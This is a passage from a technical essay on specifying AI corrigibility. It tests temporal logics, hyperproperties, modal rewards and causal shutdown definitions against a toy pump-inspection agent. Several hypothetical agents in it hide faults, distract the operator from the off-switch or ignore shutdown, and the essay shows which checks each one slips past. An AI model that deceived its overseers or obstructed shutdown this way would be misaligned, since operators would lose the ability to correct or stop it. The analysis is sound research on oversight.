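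Neither rule singles out the candid agent when the operator lets some faults wait. No other trace property can either, because the steerer's trace set is again a subset of the candid agent's. An engineer would naturally respond by recording even more. If the operator presses exactly when the pressure exceeds six bar, the log can include the pressure, and the rule can become "if the pressure exceeds six bar, then pressed". The candid agent satisfies this rule, and the steerer violates it when it distracts the operator.

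This works if the operator's reasons for pressing are facts that a sensor can register and that somebody has listed in advance. For a pump, that may be realistic. The operator of a more capable system might want to stop it because of a news report, a change of plan or a bad feeling about its last answer. What the engineer really wants to log is whether the operator would have pressed if nobody had interfered with her, and no instrument measures that. (She could also log the agent's internal workings, which would bring in its motives.)

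### Histories or counterfactuals

The same question came up in a discussion under Byrnes's post, though there it concerned what an AI should prefer. Byrnes was arguing against the idea that a powerful AI must care only about future states of the world, meaning how things stand long after it has finished acting. He was sceptical that such preferences could produce corrigibility. His example is the difference between "the humans will remain in control" and "the humans will ultimately wind up in control". An AI could bring about the latter by taking all power away from people now and handing it back much later. Telling the two apart requires looking at the whole history, not just the final state. In the original version of the post, Byrnes therefore described "being able to turn off the AI when we want to" as a matter of trajectories, or entire histories.

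A commenter objected that corrigibility is a matter of counterfactuals. On this view, people care whether the history would contain somebody turning the AI off if they wanted that, rather than whether it does contain this, and that is a claim about what would follow if their choices were different.

Byrnes tested the objection with a ranking of three histories. In the best, he does not press the off-switch. In the next best, he presses it and the AI turns off, and in the worst, he presses it and the AI does not turn off. He asked whether this ranking is a preference about counterfactuals or simply one about histories.

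The commenter answered that the problem was the lack of a counterfactual in the ranking. The ranking covers whether Byrnes presses the switch, so it gives the AI a reason to manipulate that decision. It requires only that the press and the shutdown occur together, while Byrnes probably wants his attempt to press the switch to cause the shutdown.

The pump example supports the commenter's point. If the three kinds of history score 2, 1 and 0 points, the reassuring agent gets 2 points in every run because it is never switched off. The candid agent gets 2 points when the pump is sound and 1 when it has a fault, for an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. An AI that maximises this score will therefore choose constant reassurance over candour.

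Even when an agent is honest, its shutdown can coincide with a press of the switch without being caused by it. Imagine an agent that reports truthfully and cuts its own power one minute after every report of a fault, whether or not anybody has pressed the switch. If the operator always presses within that minute, the agent's traces are exactly those of the candid agent, with a report, then a press, then a shutdown. But the switch isn't connected to anything, so pressing it after a "fine" report wouldn't stop the agent.

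The commenter also put the point in a formula that amounts to the one-trace argument in other notation. Let d(π) be the history that results from deploying the policy π, and suppose that somebody values policies only for the histories they produce. Her valuation u then has the form

u(π) = v(d(π))

where v assigns values to histories. If two policies lead to the same history, d gives the same result for both, and so does u. On a day when the pump is sound, she has to value the candid agent and the reassuring agent equally.

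Byrnes replied that they had been talking past each other, because he had taken the human's point of view and the commenter the AI's. He then made a stronger proposal, which was to score every possible history of the universe, seen from a God's-eye view, by how corrigible the AI is being. Histories in which the AI disables the switch or manipulates people score badly. The score may even depend on what is going on inside the AI's algorithm and what the AI is trying to do. He suggested that an AI that ranks histories by this score would be corrigible.

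This is a good reply, but it changes what a history contains. An engineer's log leaves out most of what happens, whereas Byrnes's histories include everything, even the AI's program. Two agents with different programs then never have the same history, so the premise that they can leave equal traces is false. Scoring can distinguish the candid agent from the reassuring one even when there is no fault. But it does so by examining the policy, which is now part of the history, and working out what the agent would do if there were a fault, so the counterfactual is now part of the scoring.

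The commenter accepted that such a score would achieve corrigibility using only preferences over histories, but raised a problem of self-reference. If the history includes the AI's own reasoning, a ranking might favour histories in which the AI runs one particular simple program. An AI that searches through many programs and settles on that one is running the search, not the simple program, so it can't achieve the history it prefers. The commenter also expected that in practice an AI's model of the world would not treat the AI as just another part of the universe.

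Another commenter, ADifferentAnonymous, pointed out that Soares and colleagues had already used preferences over whole histories. They defined their utility function over triples of an action, an observation and a second action, which are the complete histories of their three-step model. Their agent could still prefer the manipulative action, so defining preferences over histories instead of final states does not remove the incentive to manipulate.

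The two sides ended up closer than the exchange suggests. Byrnes said that his own proposal would rely on an abstract concept involving causality, counterfactuals and self-reference, and he thought much of the dispute was about terminology. In the edited post, he replaced "preferences over trajectories" with "other kinds of preferences", meaning any that are not purely about future states. In his sketch, the AI rates each possible plan by how well it fits both the goal, such as making paperclips, and the concept "the humans will remain in control".

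A later commenter found this too vague and challenged Byrnes to build a toy environment and define the concept mathematically. Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to formalise such a fuzzy concept, and that he had only meant to rebut the claim that the approach was doomed from the start. We can at least begin to formalise it for the pump. The operator remains in control if the agent would stop whenever she pressed, if she would learn of any fault, and if she could press whenever she wanted to. Each of these conditions concerns what would or could happen, so no set of traces from the original log expresses them.

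## Logics that compare branches and runs

Several kinds of specification cover more than a single trace. Branching-time logics describe the different ways a run can continue from a given point. Hyperproperties describe all of a system's runs together. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a numerical reward, researchers have defined rewards that depend on what the agent's surroundings make possible. All three improve on LTL for the pump, but each still accepts some of the bad agents.

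### What can happen next

Computation tree logic (CTL) is the best-known branching-time logic. Its formulas describe a model rather than a log. The model is a diagram of states, with arrows from each state to the states that can follow it. The letter A in front of a temporal operator means "on every branch from here", and E means "on some branch from here". EX pressed is true in a state if at least one arrow leads from it to a state where pressed is true. The robot requirement that LTL could not express, "it is always possible to reach D", is written AG EF D in CTL.

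The corresponding requirement for the switch is AG EX pressed, "it is always possible that the switch is pressed next". In the inspection example the operator acts only after a report, so the requirement needs to hold only there:

AG(report → EX pressed)

Here "report" is true at the step where the agent sends its report, whatever the report contains.

Whether an agent passes depends on how the engineer models the operator. Suppose the model leaves her choice open, so that after every report one arrow leads to a press and another to no press, unless the agent interferes. The candid agent and the reassuring agent both pass, because the button works just as well after a false "fine" as after a true one. The conditional steerer fails, because it distracts the operator whenever she moves to press, so no arrow leads from its report to a press.

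This formula admits the candid agent and excludes the steerer without mentioning the fault or the distraction. No trace property can do both when the operator lets some faults wait. But the engineer has to know how the agent behaves to draw the arrows, and the formula excludes the steerer only if the distraction always works. If the operator isn't distracted one time in a hundred, a press is possible again and the steerer passes, because CTL ignores how likely a branch is.

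The refusing agent on a new pump also fails the shutdown rule in the open model. The model includes a press after every report, even if nobody ever presses in practice, so the agent no longer satisfies the rule vacuously. An LTL check on this model would also catch the agent, so the improvement comes from the model rather than from CTL.

Now suppose that the model fixes the operator's responses, so that she presses after "fault" and never after "fine". The requirement above then fails even the candid agent, because no press can follow a true "fine". A weaker formula, EF pressed, works better if the engineer checks it at the start of the inspection. The candid agent passes, because the pump may have a fault, and the reassuring agent fails. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a requirement of the same form, "some run terminates, though not all of them must", and point out that no linear-time formula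 expresses it. (The reverse also happens. LTL can require that every run eventually stays in good states for ever, and CTL cannot.)

However, an agent that ignores the pump and raises occasional false alarms also passes. Adding the fault to the model doesn't exclude this agent, because AG(fault → EF pressed) is still true. Whenever the pump is faulty, there is a branch on which the agent happens to report "fault". The stricter formula AG(fault → AF pressed) excludes the agent, but it is only the trace rule G(fault → F pressed) written in CTL.

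Both ways of modelling the operator are acceptable. The open model captures what she is able to do but leaves out her reasons. Fixing her responses captures those reasons but removes her freedom to act otherwise. An engineer could check EX pressed on the open model and EF pressed on the model with fixed responses, but the agent with the random alarms passes both checks.

### What the operator can bring about

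In CTL, "the agent can end up off" covers both an operator who stops the agent and an agent that stops of its own accord. An agent that ignores the switch but shuts itself down on one day in ten satisfies EF off. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, separates the two. It treats the model as a game in which each player chooses moves. The formula

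⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F off

is true if the operator has a strategy that leads to "off" whatever the other players do. With the candid agent and the reassuring agent, she has one: press the switch. With the refusing agent a press has no effect, and with the conditional steerer she never gets to press. ATL can therefore express two of the three conditions for control, namely that the agent would stop if she pressed and that she could press if she wanted to.

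The reassuring agent still passes, and it is hard to call what the operator has control. A driver with good brakes and a blacked-out windscreen can stop the car at any moment, but she can't stop it when somebody steps into the road. What the operator needs is the ability to stop the agent when there is a reason to. If a fault is the only such reason, the requirement is:

⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F(end ∧ (off ↔ fault))

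In words, she has a strategy by which, at the end of the inspection, the agent is off if the pump has a fault and running if it doesn't.

In standard ATL, the reassuring agent satisfies even this formula, because a strategy may depend on the complete state of the game, including the hidden fault. "Press exactly when the pump has a fault" therefore counts as a strategy, although the operator can't follow it because she can't see the fault. Later versions of ATL allow only strategies that prescribe the same move in situations that look the same to the player. Under this restriction, the reassuring agent fails the formula, because when it reports "fine", the operator must either always press, which stops sound pumps, or never press, which leaves faulty ones running. The candid agent passes, because "press after 'fault'" uses only what she can see.

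This version is correct for every agent considered so far, but it fails for an agent that swaps the words, reporting "fault" for every sound pump and "fine" for every faulty one. The formula is true of this agent because a winning strategy exists, which is to press after "fine". The information reaches the operator, but she can't use it because she doesn't know this strategy and will keep pressing after "fault".

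| Agent | Press possible after every report (her choice open) | Press possible at some point (her responses fixed) | She can stop it exactly when there is a fault, using only what she sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid agent | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Reassuring agent | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Refusing agent | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Conditional steerer | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Agent with random alarms | Passes | Passes | Fails |
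| Agent that swaps the words | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last column does best, but the engineer has to write into the formula what is worth stopping for, here a fault.

### Properties of whole sets of runs

A CTL formula can describe many branches but can't compare them because, as Koleini and colleagues explain, only one path is in scope at any place in the formula. Hyperproperties can express such comparisons because they are conditions on a system's whole set of traces.

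HyperLTL is a language for writing many hyperproperties down. A formula begins with quantifiers over the system's traces, ∀π ("for every trace π") or ∃π ("for some trace π"), and continues as in LTL, with a subscript on each fact to show which trace it belongs to. A formula with a single ∀ is an ordinary LTL requirement. For the pump, the interesting formula has a single ∃:

∃π. F pressed_π

The formula means "some run contains a press". The candid agent satisfies it because its trace set contains such a run, the one in which it reports a fault. The reassuring agent's trace set contains no such run, so the formula excludes that agent. The formula uses only the three entries of the original log. The subset proof doesn't apply, because a system can lose this property when traces are removed from its trace set.

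Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty subset-closed if, whenever it allows a set of traces, it also allows every subset of that set. Since the reassuring agent's traces are a subset of the candid agent's, a subset-closed hyperproperty that allows the candid agent must also allow the reassuring one. Clarkson and Schneider also extend the concept of safety to hyperproperties. An ordinary safety property forbids some bad thing that an observer can recognise in finite time. For a safety hyperproperty, the bad thing is a finite collection of unfinished runs, such as two runs that together leak a secret. They prove that every safety hyperproperty is subset-closed, so none can allow the candid agent while ruling out the reassuring one.

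Safety hyperproperties are the ones that an engineer can refute with logs. If the bad thing involves at most k runs, she can also verify the requirement by modelling k copies of the system side by side and checking an ordinary safety property of the combination. "Some run contains a press" belongs to the opposite class, which Clarkson and Schneider call hyperliveness. One logged press would prove it, but no finite set of logs can disprove it because the system might still have another run with a press.

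Requiring a single press is also too weak a test, because the reassuring agent passes if a visitor leans on the switch. The engineer can instead require a press after a report of "fault", but the agent with the random alarms satisfies that too. No hyperproperty over the original log can exclude this agent while admitting the candid one, because the two have exactly the same trace set. Agents that produce the same trace can now receive different verdicts, but only if their trace sets differ.

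### Influence, secrets and honest warnings

Corrigibility forbids manipulation, and computer security has a long-established way to forbid influence. Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, divides a system's users into those who are cleared to see secrets and those who are not. The system satisfies noninterference if removing all the cleared users' commands would leave the other users' observations unchanged. Observational determinism, a related condition for systems that may behave in several ways, requires any two runs that start with the same public input to look the same to the public throughout.

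To ban the agent's influence on the operator, an engineer could treat the agent's reports as the secret and the operator's decision as the public output. In HyperLTL:

∀π. ∀π′. G(pressed_π ↔ pressed_π′)

Whether she presses must then be the same in any two runs. The candid agent violates this condition because she presses after "fault" and not after "fine". The reassuring agent satisfies it because she never presses. A ban on all influence therefore forbids honest warnings and permits constant reassurance, the opposite of what the engineer wanted.

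Hyperproperties compare only runs that the system can produce, which is why the reassuring agent counts as having no influence. When the pump is faulty, the operator leaves the switch alone only because of the agent's report. But detecting that influence would require comparing the actual run with one in which the agent reports the fault, and the system has no such run because the agent always does the same thing.

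A variant called noninference has the same problem. Clarkson and colleagues define it with one universal and one existential quantifier, so that for every run there must be another in which the secret inputs are blank and everything public is the same. Neither pump agent is ever silent, so both fail. Suppose the engineer adds a silent run to the model, and the operator doesn't press when she hears nothing. The reassuring agent then passes because each of its runs ends just like the silent one, but the candid agent fails because the operator presses in one of its runs.

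Security engineers have faced the problem of an over-strict ban before, because some programs must reveal a secret to do their job. A password checker, for example, must reveal whether the password was right. Declassification policies permit chosen information flows like this one. Clarkson and colleagues give a HyperLTL formula for the checker that requires two runs to look alike to the public only if they start with the same public input and the password was correct in both or in neither.

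A similar policy for the pump would let the agent influence the operator only through the facts about the pump. Suppose the log includes the pressure, the candid agent reports it truthfully, and the operator presses when it exceeds some limit that she has never written down. The policy is:

∀π. ∀π′. G(pressure_π = pressure_π′) → G(pressed_π ↔ pressed_π′)

Two runs with the same pressure must lead to the same decision. The candid agent passes, and the agent with the random alarms fails because it sometimes triggers a press at a pressure where the operator otherwise leaves the switch alone. The reassuring agent passes because declassification allows information to flow but does not require it to. Also requiring that some run contain a press excludes both the reassuring agent and a steerer that distracts the operator every time.

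A fixed trace rule such as "if the pressure exceeds six bar, then pressed" works only if the engineer knows the operator's limit. Together, these two formulas avoid that need, because the hyperproperty requires the operator's decisions to depend on the pressure without specifying how.

That freedom also lets a more selective steerer pass. Suppose the operator's limit is six bar, and the steerer distracts her whenever the pressure is between six and eight bar but lets her press above eight. Her decisions still depend only on the pressure, and some runs contain a press, so the steerer passes. Its trace set is the same as that of a candid agent working for an operator whose limit is eight bar, so no hyperproperty over this log can distinguish the two agents. The two cases differ in what the operator would have done at seven bar if the agent had left her alone.

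Clarkson and Schneider offer a partial solution. They treat a policy about several systems, such as a requirement that they do the same job with different code, as a hyperproperty of one large system that runs them side by side. An engineer could compare two versions of the pump, one with its agent connected and one with it disconnected, and check whether the operator's limit is the same in both. But someone has to build or model the second system, which already amounts to an intervention on the agent.

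Security research also suggests limiting the amount of influence instead of its content. For a deterministic program whose secret is equally likely to take any value, Clarkson and colleagues express a leak of at most n bits as the requirement that no 2ⁿ + 1 runs share the same public input and all look different to the public. When n = 1, this rules out any three such runs. An agent that can only report "fine" or "fault" meets this limit, while one that writes its own pleas against being switched off exceeds it. The limit would therefore prevent elaborate persuasion and still allow a warning, but it would not stop the reassuring agent, because a false "fine" also fits within it.

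All of these checks need a model of the whole system. Clarkson and colleagues call the checking method they implemented impractical for real-world programs, because its running time grows exponentially with the size of the program and doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. The pump is easy to check because it has only a few states, but nobody has a comparable diagram for a large language model.

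### Training agents on hyperproperties

Where no model exists, an engineer might train an agent on the formula instead. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) does this for HyperLTL. In its example, a firefighter and a medic move on a grid. The firefighter must put out every fire, and the medic must reach every victim. The two must stay within two cells of each other, and the medic may not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put out the fire there. The specification has the form "for every path of the firefighter there is a path of the medic such that …".

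The method first replaces each "there is a path" with a function that produces the second path from the first, a standard technique in logic called Skolemization. It then turns the rest of the formula into a number that measures the margin by which a group of sampled paths satisfies the formula. "Always" takes the worst value along the path, and "eventually" takes the best. Finally, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses this number as the reward.

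On a 3 × 3 grid, after 5,000 training episodes, the rescue took about 144 steps on average, compared with 787 for the same learning algorithm with a hand-written reward. For collision avoidance, Hsu and colleagues compared their method on four maps with a "shield", a program that blocks unsafe moves during learning. Their agents reached the goals in far fewer steps on three of the maps and in slightly more on the fourth. But on two maps they still collided occasionally, whereas the shielded agents never did.

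These experiments don't carry over directly to the off-switch, because the method learns a separate policy for each quantified trace. That suits a firefighter and a medic, who are two agents. For the pump, a formula such as "for every run without a press there is a run with one" should constrain different runs of one agent. The method could satisfy it by training two agents, one that always reassures the operator and another that raises the alarm, and an engineer could then deploy only the first. To rule this out, training would have to use the same policy for both traces, which changes the optimisation problem that Hsu and colleagues solve.

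### Rewards that depend on what is possible

An ordinary reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that many sensible instructions don't fit this form. "You should always be *able* to return to the start" doesn't tell the agent to return, and whether it complies depends on where it could go from each state. They call such tasks modal and define a modal reward function as

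R◇(s, a, τ)

where τ is the transition function of the environment, which gives the probability of each next state after each action in each state. The reward can therefore depend on parts of the environment that the agent never visits. One of their examples gives the agent 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it cannot get back to the start.

The ability to switch an agent off is modal in the same sense. Suppose an agent can run on either of two computers, and the off-switch cuts the power to only one of them. A modal reward can subtract 1 for every step the agent runs on the other computer. The agent then has a reason to stay on the computer the switch controls, even if nobody ever presses the switch. This is close to the fourth criterion of Soares and colleagues, that the agent preserve the programmers' ability to shut it down.

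Skalse and Abate's Theorem 3 compares modal rewards with ordinary ones. It has two parts:

- For any modal reward and any given transition function τ, there is an ordinary reward that ranks all policies in the same way in that environment.
- Unless the modal reward is vacuous, no single ordinary reward ranks policies as it does in every environment.

Here, the dependence on τ is "vacuous" if some ordinary reward produces the same ranking for every τ, so the second part follows directly from the definition. The first part holds because, once τ is fixed, R◇(s, a, τ) depends only on s and a, which makes it an ordinary reward.

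The two-computer example is a non-vacuous case. The switch reaches only computer 1 in building 1 and only computer 2 in building 2. One agent always stays on computer 1, and another always stays on computer 2. As long as nobody presses the switch, each agent goes through the same states and actions in both buildings, so an ordinary reward gives it the same score in both. If that reward gives the first agent the higher score in building 1, it must also do so in building 2, where the modal reward gives the second agent the higher score.

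The first part of the theorem shows that a trace specification can be enough when the environment is known. In a known building, the engineer can look up which computer the switch reaches and replace the modal requirement with the rule "never run on computer 2", a trace property that a monitor can check. More generally, an engineer can label states with facts about what the environment makes possible, and a trace specification can refer to those labels. A trace specification is unable to express what an agent's surroundings permit only if it has to work unchanged in environments nobody has examined.

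Skalse and Abate reply that listing all the relevant states by hand is laborious, requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents learn in environments that nobody has described. This objection is weaker for a single pump, since somebody has to check the wiring of the off-switch anyway. It is stronger for an agent that can copy itself to computers its developers have never heard of, where a list made in advance won't help.

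Skalse and Abate also concede that if the goal is only to make one chosen policy the best available, an ordinary reward can do that for any policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The engineer could give one point for each action that the candid agent would take and none for any other, provided that the reward can depend on the fault. They still require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, and the ranking then determines which inferior policy training produces.

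However, a modal reward can't replace a judgement about the agent itself. It depends on τ, which describes how the world responds to the agent's actions, and not on what the agent would do in states it never reaches. If the operator is part of the environment, τ also includes her reaction to every possible report, which nobody knows in detail. Even then, the conditional steerer earns the same reward as the candid agent in every run in which the operator never moves to press.

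### Policies that differ only off the visited path

Other ways of specifying objectives might do better here. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares seventeen of them, including ordinary rewards, LTL, several kinds of multi-objective reward, and arbitrary functions on trajectories. An objective written in any of these formalisms ranks the policies available in an environment. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking that the other can, in every environment. Subramani and colleagues determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

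LTL ranks policies by the probability that their trajectories satisfy a formula. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces one trajectory, which either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so a formula can sort such policies into at most two groups. Suppose an engineer knows that a pump is faulty and wants to rank the candid agent first, the refusing agent second because it at least reports the fault, and the reassuring agent last. If each agent produces one trajectory, no LTL formula can give this ranking.

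A more serious limit applies to nearly all the formalisms. A policy and an environment together determine how likely each trajectory is, and Subramani and colleagues call this distribution a trajectory lottery. In the most general formalism based on it, the designer may rank the lotteries in any order. This formalism is exactly as expressive as the most general form of multi-objective reward. They prove that even so, it can't express a preference between two policies that act identically in every state they have some chance of visiting, because such policies produce the same lottery.

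Only two of the seventeen formalisms can rank the candid agent above the conditional steerer when the operator never has a reason to press. One assigns a number directly to each policy, and the other ranks the policies explicitly. The remaining fifteen, including LTL and ordinary rewards, must rank the two agents equally in that case.

Hardly anything in the real world has a probability of exactly zero. If the operator moves to press once in a million runs, the lotteries differ, and the fifteen formalisms no longer have to rank the two agents equally. Suppose the objective is the average of a score between 0 and 1 for each run. The agents act differently in at most one run in a million, so their averages differ by at most 0.000001. The specification would then rank them correctly, but a training process that estimates the average from a few thousand runs would almost certainly not detect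 the difference.

The two formalisms that escape this limitation are mathematically simple but hard to use. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms they compare is tractable to optimise in general. A designer who scores policies directly also needs a way to work out what each policy would do in situations that do not arise.

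## Definitions that intervene on the switch or the operator

If a pump never breaks, its log contains no presses and doesn't show what a press would do. A causal model can fill this gap because it describes how each fact depends on the others. An engineer can use it to work out what would change if somebody set one fact by hand.

### Setting a variable from outside

A structural causal model lists some variables and gives each one a function that computes its value from other variables and chance. The inspection example needs four:

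- Fault: chance determines it, with probability 0.1.
- Report: the agent's policy determines it from the fault.
- Press: the operator's habits determine it from the report.
- Running or off: the agent's policy determines it from the press.

The intervention do(press) replaces the operator's habits with the constant "pressed" and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In practice, a technician presses the switch remotely, regardless of the report.

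Intervening is different from selecting the runs in which the operator pressed. With the candid agent, she presses only after "fault", so the pump is faulty in every run with a press. Under do(press), the probability of a fault stays at 0.1, because a press from outside doesn't depend on the state of the pump. With the reassuring agent, there are no runs with a press to select, but do(press) still has a definite result: the agent stops.

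Carey and Everitt use such models to define a shutdown problem, in which the agent makes one decision before the human's request and one after it. In the inspection example, the agent first decides what to report and then whether to stop. They treat the decision to stop and the shutdown itself as separate variables, because an agent may decide to stop but fail to do so, for example if it has created subagents that carry on without it.

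### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Let H = 0 stand for a request to shut down, S = 0 for shutdown, and U for the human's utility. U_off is the utility she would get if the agent shut down, and E is an expected value. Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

1. **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If someone sets the request from outside, the agent is certain to shut down.
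2. **Vigilance:** with probability 1, the human requests shutdown whenever E[U | o] < E[U_off | o], where o is everything she has observed. In other words, she asks the agent to stop whenever stopping is the better bet on her information.
3. **Caution:** E[U_off] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the agent down leaves her no worse off than a neutral level of 0.

The definition requires caution because an agent can make itself indispensable. Suppose the pump agent has also taken over the building's cooling, so that stopping it lowers the operator's utility by 20. A fault that lowers her utility by 10 is then no reason to press the switch, and she counts as vigilant if she leaves it alone. But E[U_off] is −20, so the agent isn't cautious.

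An agent that meets all three conditions gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. If the human's observations make shutdown the better option, she requests it and the agent complies. If they don't, letting the agent continue is at least as good as shutdown. Either way, E[U] ≥ E[U_off], and caution makes E[U_off] at least 0.

This guarantee would still hold if obedience were replaced with the weaker condition "obedient on distribution", which covers only requests that occur, because a request that never occurs can't affect an average. But the refusing agent on a new pump meets only the weaker condition. The stronger condition protects an operator who may one day want something new.

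### Putting numbers on the pump

Let a run be worth +1 to the operator if the agent keeps operating a sound pump and −10 if it keeps operating a faulty one. Shutdown is worth 0, so every agent in the example is cautious.

With the candid agent, letting it run after "fine" is worth 1, and the operator presses the switch after "fault". She is vigilant, the agent is obedient, and the average value of an inspection is 0.9.

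The reassuring agent is also obedient, because it stops under do(press). But the operator hears "fine" every time, and on that report letting the agent run is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1

Shutdown would be worth 0, so a vigilant operator would press the switch. This operator doesn't, so the agent fails the definition. She can make this mistake without being careless, because the expected value of letting the agent run depends on its actual policy. If she mistakes the agent for a candid one, she will think that letting it run is worth 1.

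Now suppose the loss from running a faulty pump is only 5. Letting the reassuring agent run is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so vigilance no longer requires a press and the agent passes. Its reports are as useless as before. If the operator knew which pumps were faulty, she would still stop them all, raising her average from 0.4 to 0.9. The verdict changes when the loss from a faulty pump crosses 9, although the agent's behavior stays the same.

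This conflicts with Carey and Everitt's claim that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withheld information. In one version of the example, the reassuring agent withholds the one fact that would lead to its shutdown, even though the operator is vigilant throughout. Carey and Everitt concede that an agent could still manipulate a person in other ways, such as by influencing her mood, her preferences or her instructions about other matters, if it does enough good to make letting it continue worthwhile. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. But the good an agent does can also outweigh the harm of deception about shutdown, as the benefits of the sound pumps make up for the lie about the faulty one here. The concession should therefore cover deception about shutdown too.

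The table applies the definition to the agents from the earlier sections, assuming the operator presses the switch after every fault report unless something distracts her.

| Agent | Obedient? | Operator vigilant if a fault costs 10? | Operator vigilant if a fault costs 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reassuring agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refusing agent | No | Yes | Yes |
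| Conditional steerer | Yes | No | No |
| Agent with random alarms | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent that swaps the words | Yes | No | No |
| Agent that always reports "fault" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent that swaps the words passed the best ATL formula because the operator had a winning strategy that she didn't know about. It fails this definition because vigilance depends on what she actually does. The agent that always reports "fault" passes, since a vigilant human may request shutdown more often than necessary. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an agent might manipulate someone into being vigilant.

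The conditional steerer fails the definition whether letting it run is worth −10 or −5. Both values are negative given what it tells the operator about the fault, yet she does not press the switch. The definition is therefore stricter for an agent that informs the operator and then distracts her than for one that never informs her.

However, the steerer passes if the pump never breaks. Vigilance covers only observations that have some chance of occurring, whereas obedience also covers requests that have none. Do(press) doesn't detect the steerer either, because it is a surprise test of the switch, which the steerer passes.

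The verdict also depends on the operator. If she ignores every other report of a fault, she isn't vigilant, and even the candid agent fails. Carey and Everitt accept this and describe shutdown instructability as a joint property of the agent and a particular human.

A small addition to their definition would fix the easier flaw. Their models allow an intervention that replaces a variable's function with another, so an engineer can replace the agent's report with an accurate one. The definition does not currently require the operator's decision to stay the same after this replacement, but it could. The reassuring agent would then fail whatever a pump fault costs, because the operator would press the switch after an accurate report on a faulty pump. Agents that raise false alarms would fail too. The steerer would pass because its reports are already accurate, so the engineer would still need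 vigilance to catch it. The engineer would also have to decide which facts an accurate report must contain.

### When the operator changes her mind

People can test whether they control something by asking what would happen if they wanted something else. Alexander Turner suggested in 2020 that the underlying reason for wanting corrigible agents is to have this kind of control, and he called the property non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt define it precisely using a list of possible changes, each of which gives the human a new utility function and a new way of behaving. An agent is non-obstructive if, after every change on the list, the human does at least as well with the agent as she would if it shut down.

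The refusing agent on a new pump shows why this is useful. Nobody has ever pressed its switch, and the agent serves the operator well while she wants the pump to run. Suppose she came to want the pump off for cleaning, so that running was worth −1, and pressed the switch. The agent would ignore her and she would get −1 instead of 0, so the agent is obstructive.

Their Theorem 14 connects this test to shutdown instructability. An agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes that preserve vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the human stays vigilant in every situation where she was vigilant before. Non-obstruction does not require caution, so an agent can be non-obstructive by making itself indispensable.

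Non-obstruction implies obedience because, if the agent would ignore a request in some situation, we can imagine a human who makes that request and suffers terribly from being ignored. The argument for vigilance is similar. If she should request shutdown in some situation but doesn't, we can make the cost of her silence as large as necessary. In both cases she would be better off if the agent shut down.

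By this theorem, the reassuring agent is non-obstructive when a fault costs 5. That seems wrong, because a small change in what the operator wants can leave her worse off than shutdown would. If a fault costs 10 instead and she keeps her habits, she averages −0.1, while shutdown gives her 0. The theorem leaves this case out because she is no longer vigilant. If she adapts by pressing every time, she is vigilant again and gets 0, so the agent passes. With the candid agent, she would still average 0.9 without changing her habits. Comparison with shutdown is too low a standard to reveal this difference.

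Counting every change would not help, because it would make even the candid agent count as obstructive. If the operator came to hate the noise, so that running a sound pump was worth −1 to her, but she still pressed only after "fault", she would average −0.9.

Non-obstruction better distinguishes control from mere satisfaction. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user's requests and then does the opposite of what she asks. It works out what she really wants and shuts down whenever it should, so they call it shutdown aligned. But if she just wants the chatbot to do as she says, her utility is −1, whereas it would be 0 if the chatbot shut down.

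An agent of this kind also depends on its model of the user. In another example, an agent tries to learn and serve a person's hidden preferences. It has two models of how manipulation would affect what she tells it, and it is unsure which is right. If it acts on the wrong one, the plan it considers best gives her −2/3. An agent that follows her request without manipulating her gives her 2/3 under both models.

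### Agents that disregard the chance of a press

Indifference methods change the agent's reward so that it gains nothing by influencing the press. Stuart Armstrong proposed the earliest, utility indifference, in 2010. The agent receives an ordinary reward N if nobody presses, and a shutdown reward plus compensation if somebody does. The compensation makes the average reward the same in both cases, so the agent's total expected reward is simply

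E[N | no press]

Before the press, it therefore acts as if nobody could press the switch.

To apply this formula to the pump, both outcomes must have some chance, so suppose a visitor occasionally leans on the switch. Suppose also that N matches the operator's interests, with +1 for running a sound pump and −10 for running a faulty one. The candid agent scores 1, because the pump is always sound in its runs without a press. The reassuring agent scores −0.1. A utility-indifferent agent would therefore choose candour, but for a bad reason. A press removes a run from the average, so the agent benefits whenever the removed run was going badly. If a sound pump delivered only half its output on some days, the agent would score higher by reporting a false fault on those days.

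Jessica Taylor's causal indifference (2016) avoids this by replacing the condition with interventions. The agent maximises

E[N | do(no press)] + E[shutdown reward | do(press)]

The agent has to do well both with and without a press, and it can't affect how likely either is. It no longer gains anything by raising false alarms, but it doesn't gain by being candid either. Under do(no press) the agent runs the pump whatever it has reported, so the candid agent and the reassuring agent both average −0.1. If reporting a fault takes slightly more effort than saying "fine", the agent will say "fine".

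Causal indifference has one clear advantage over utility indifference. It gives the agent a reason not to create subagents that would keep running after shutdown, because the agent must also perform well when somebody presses the shutdown button.

Carey and Everitt prove that both methods can produce agents that meet their definition (the weaker version, for utility indifference). The proofs assume that an agent with no stake in the press will leave the human vigilant, and the pump shows how strong that assumption is. Carey and Everitt give their own counterexample, in which manipulating the human increases the agent's reward even if the press is taken as given. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate her, and her expected utility falls to −1/4.

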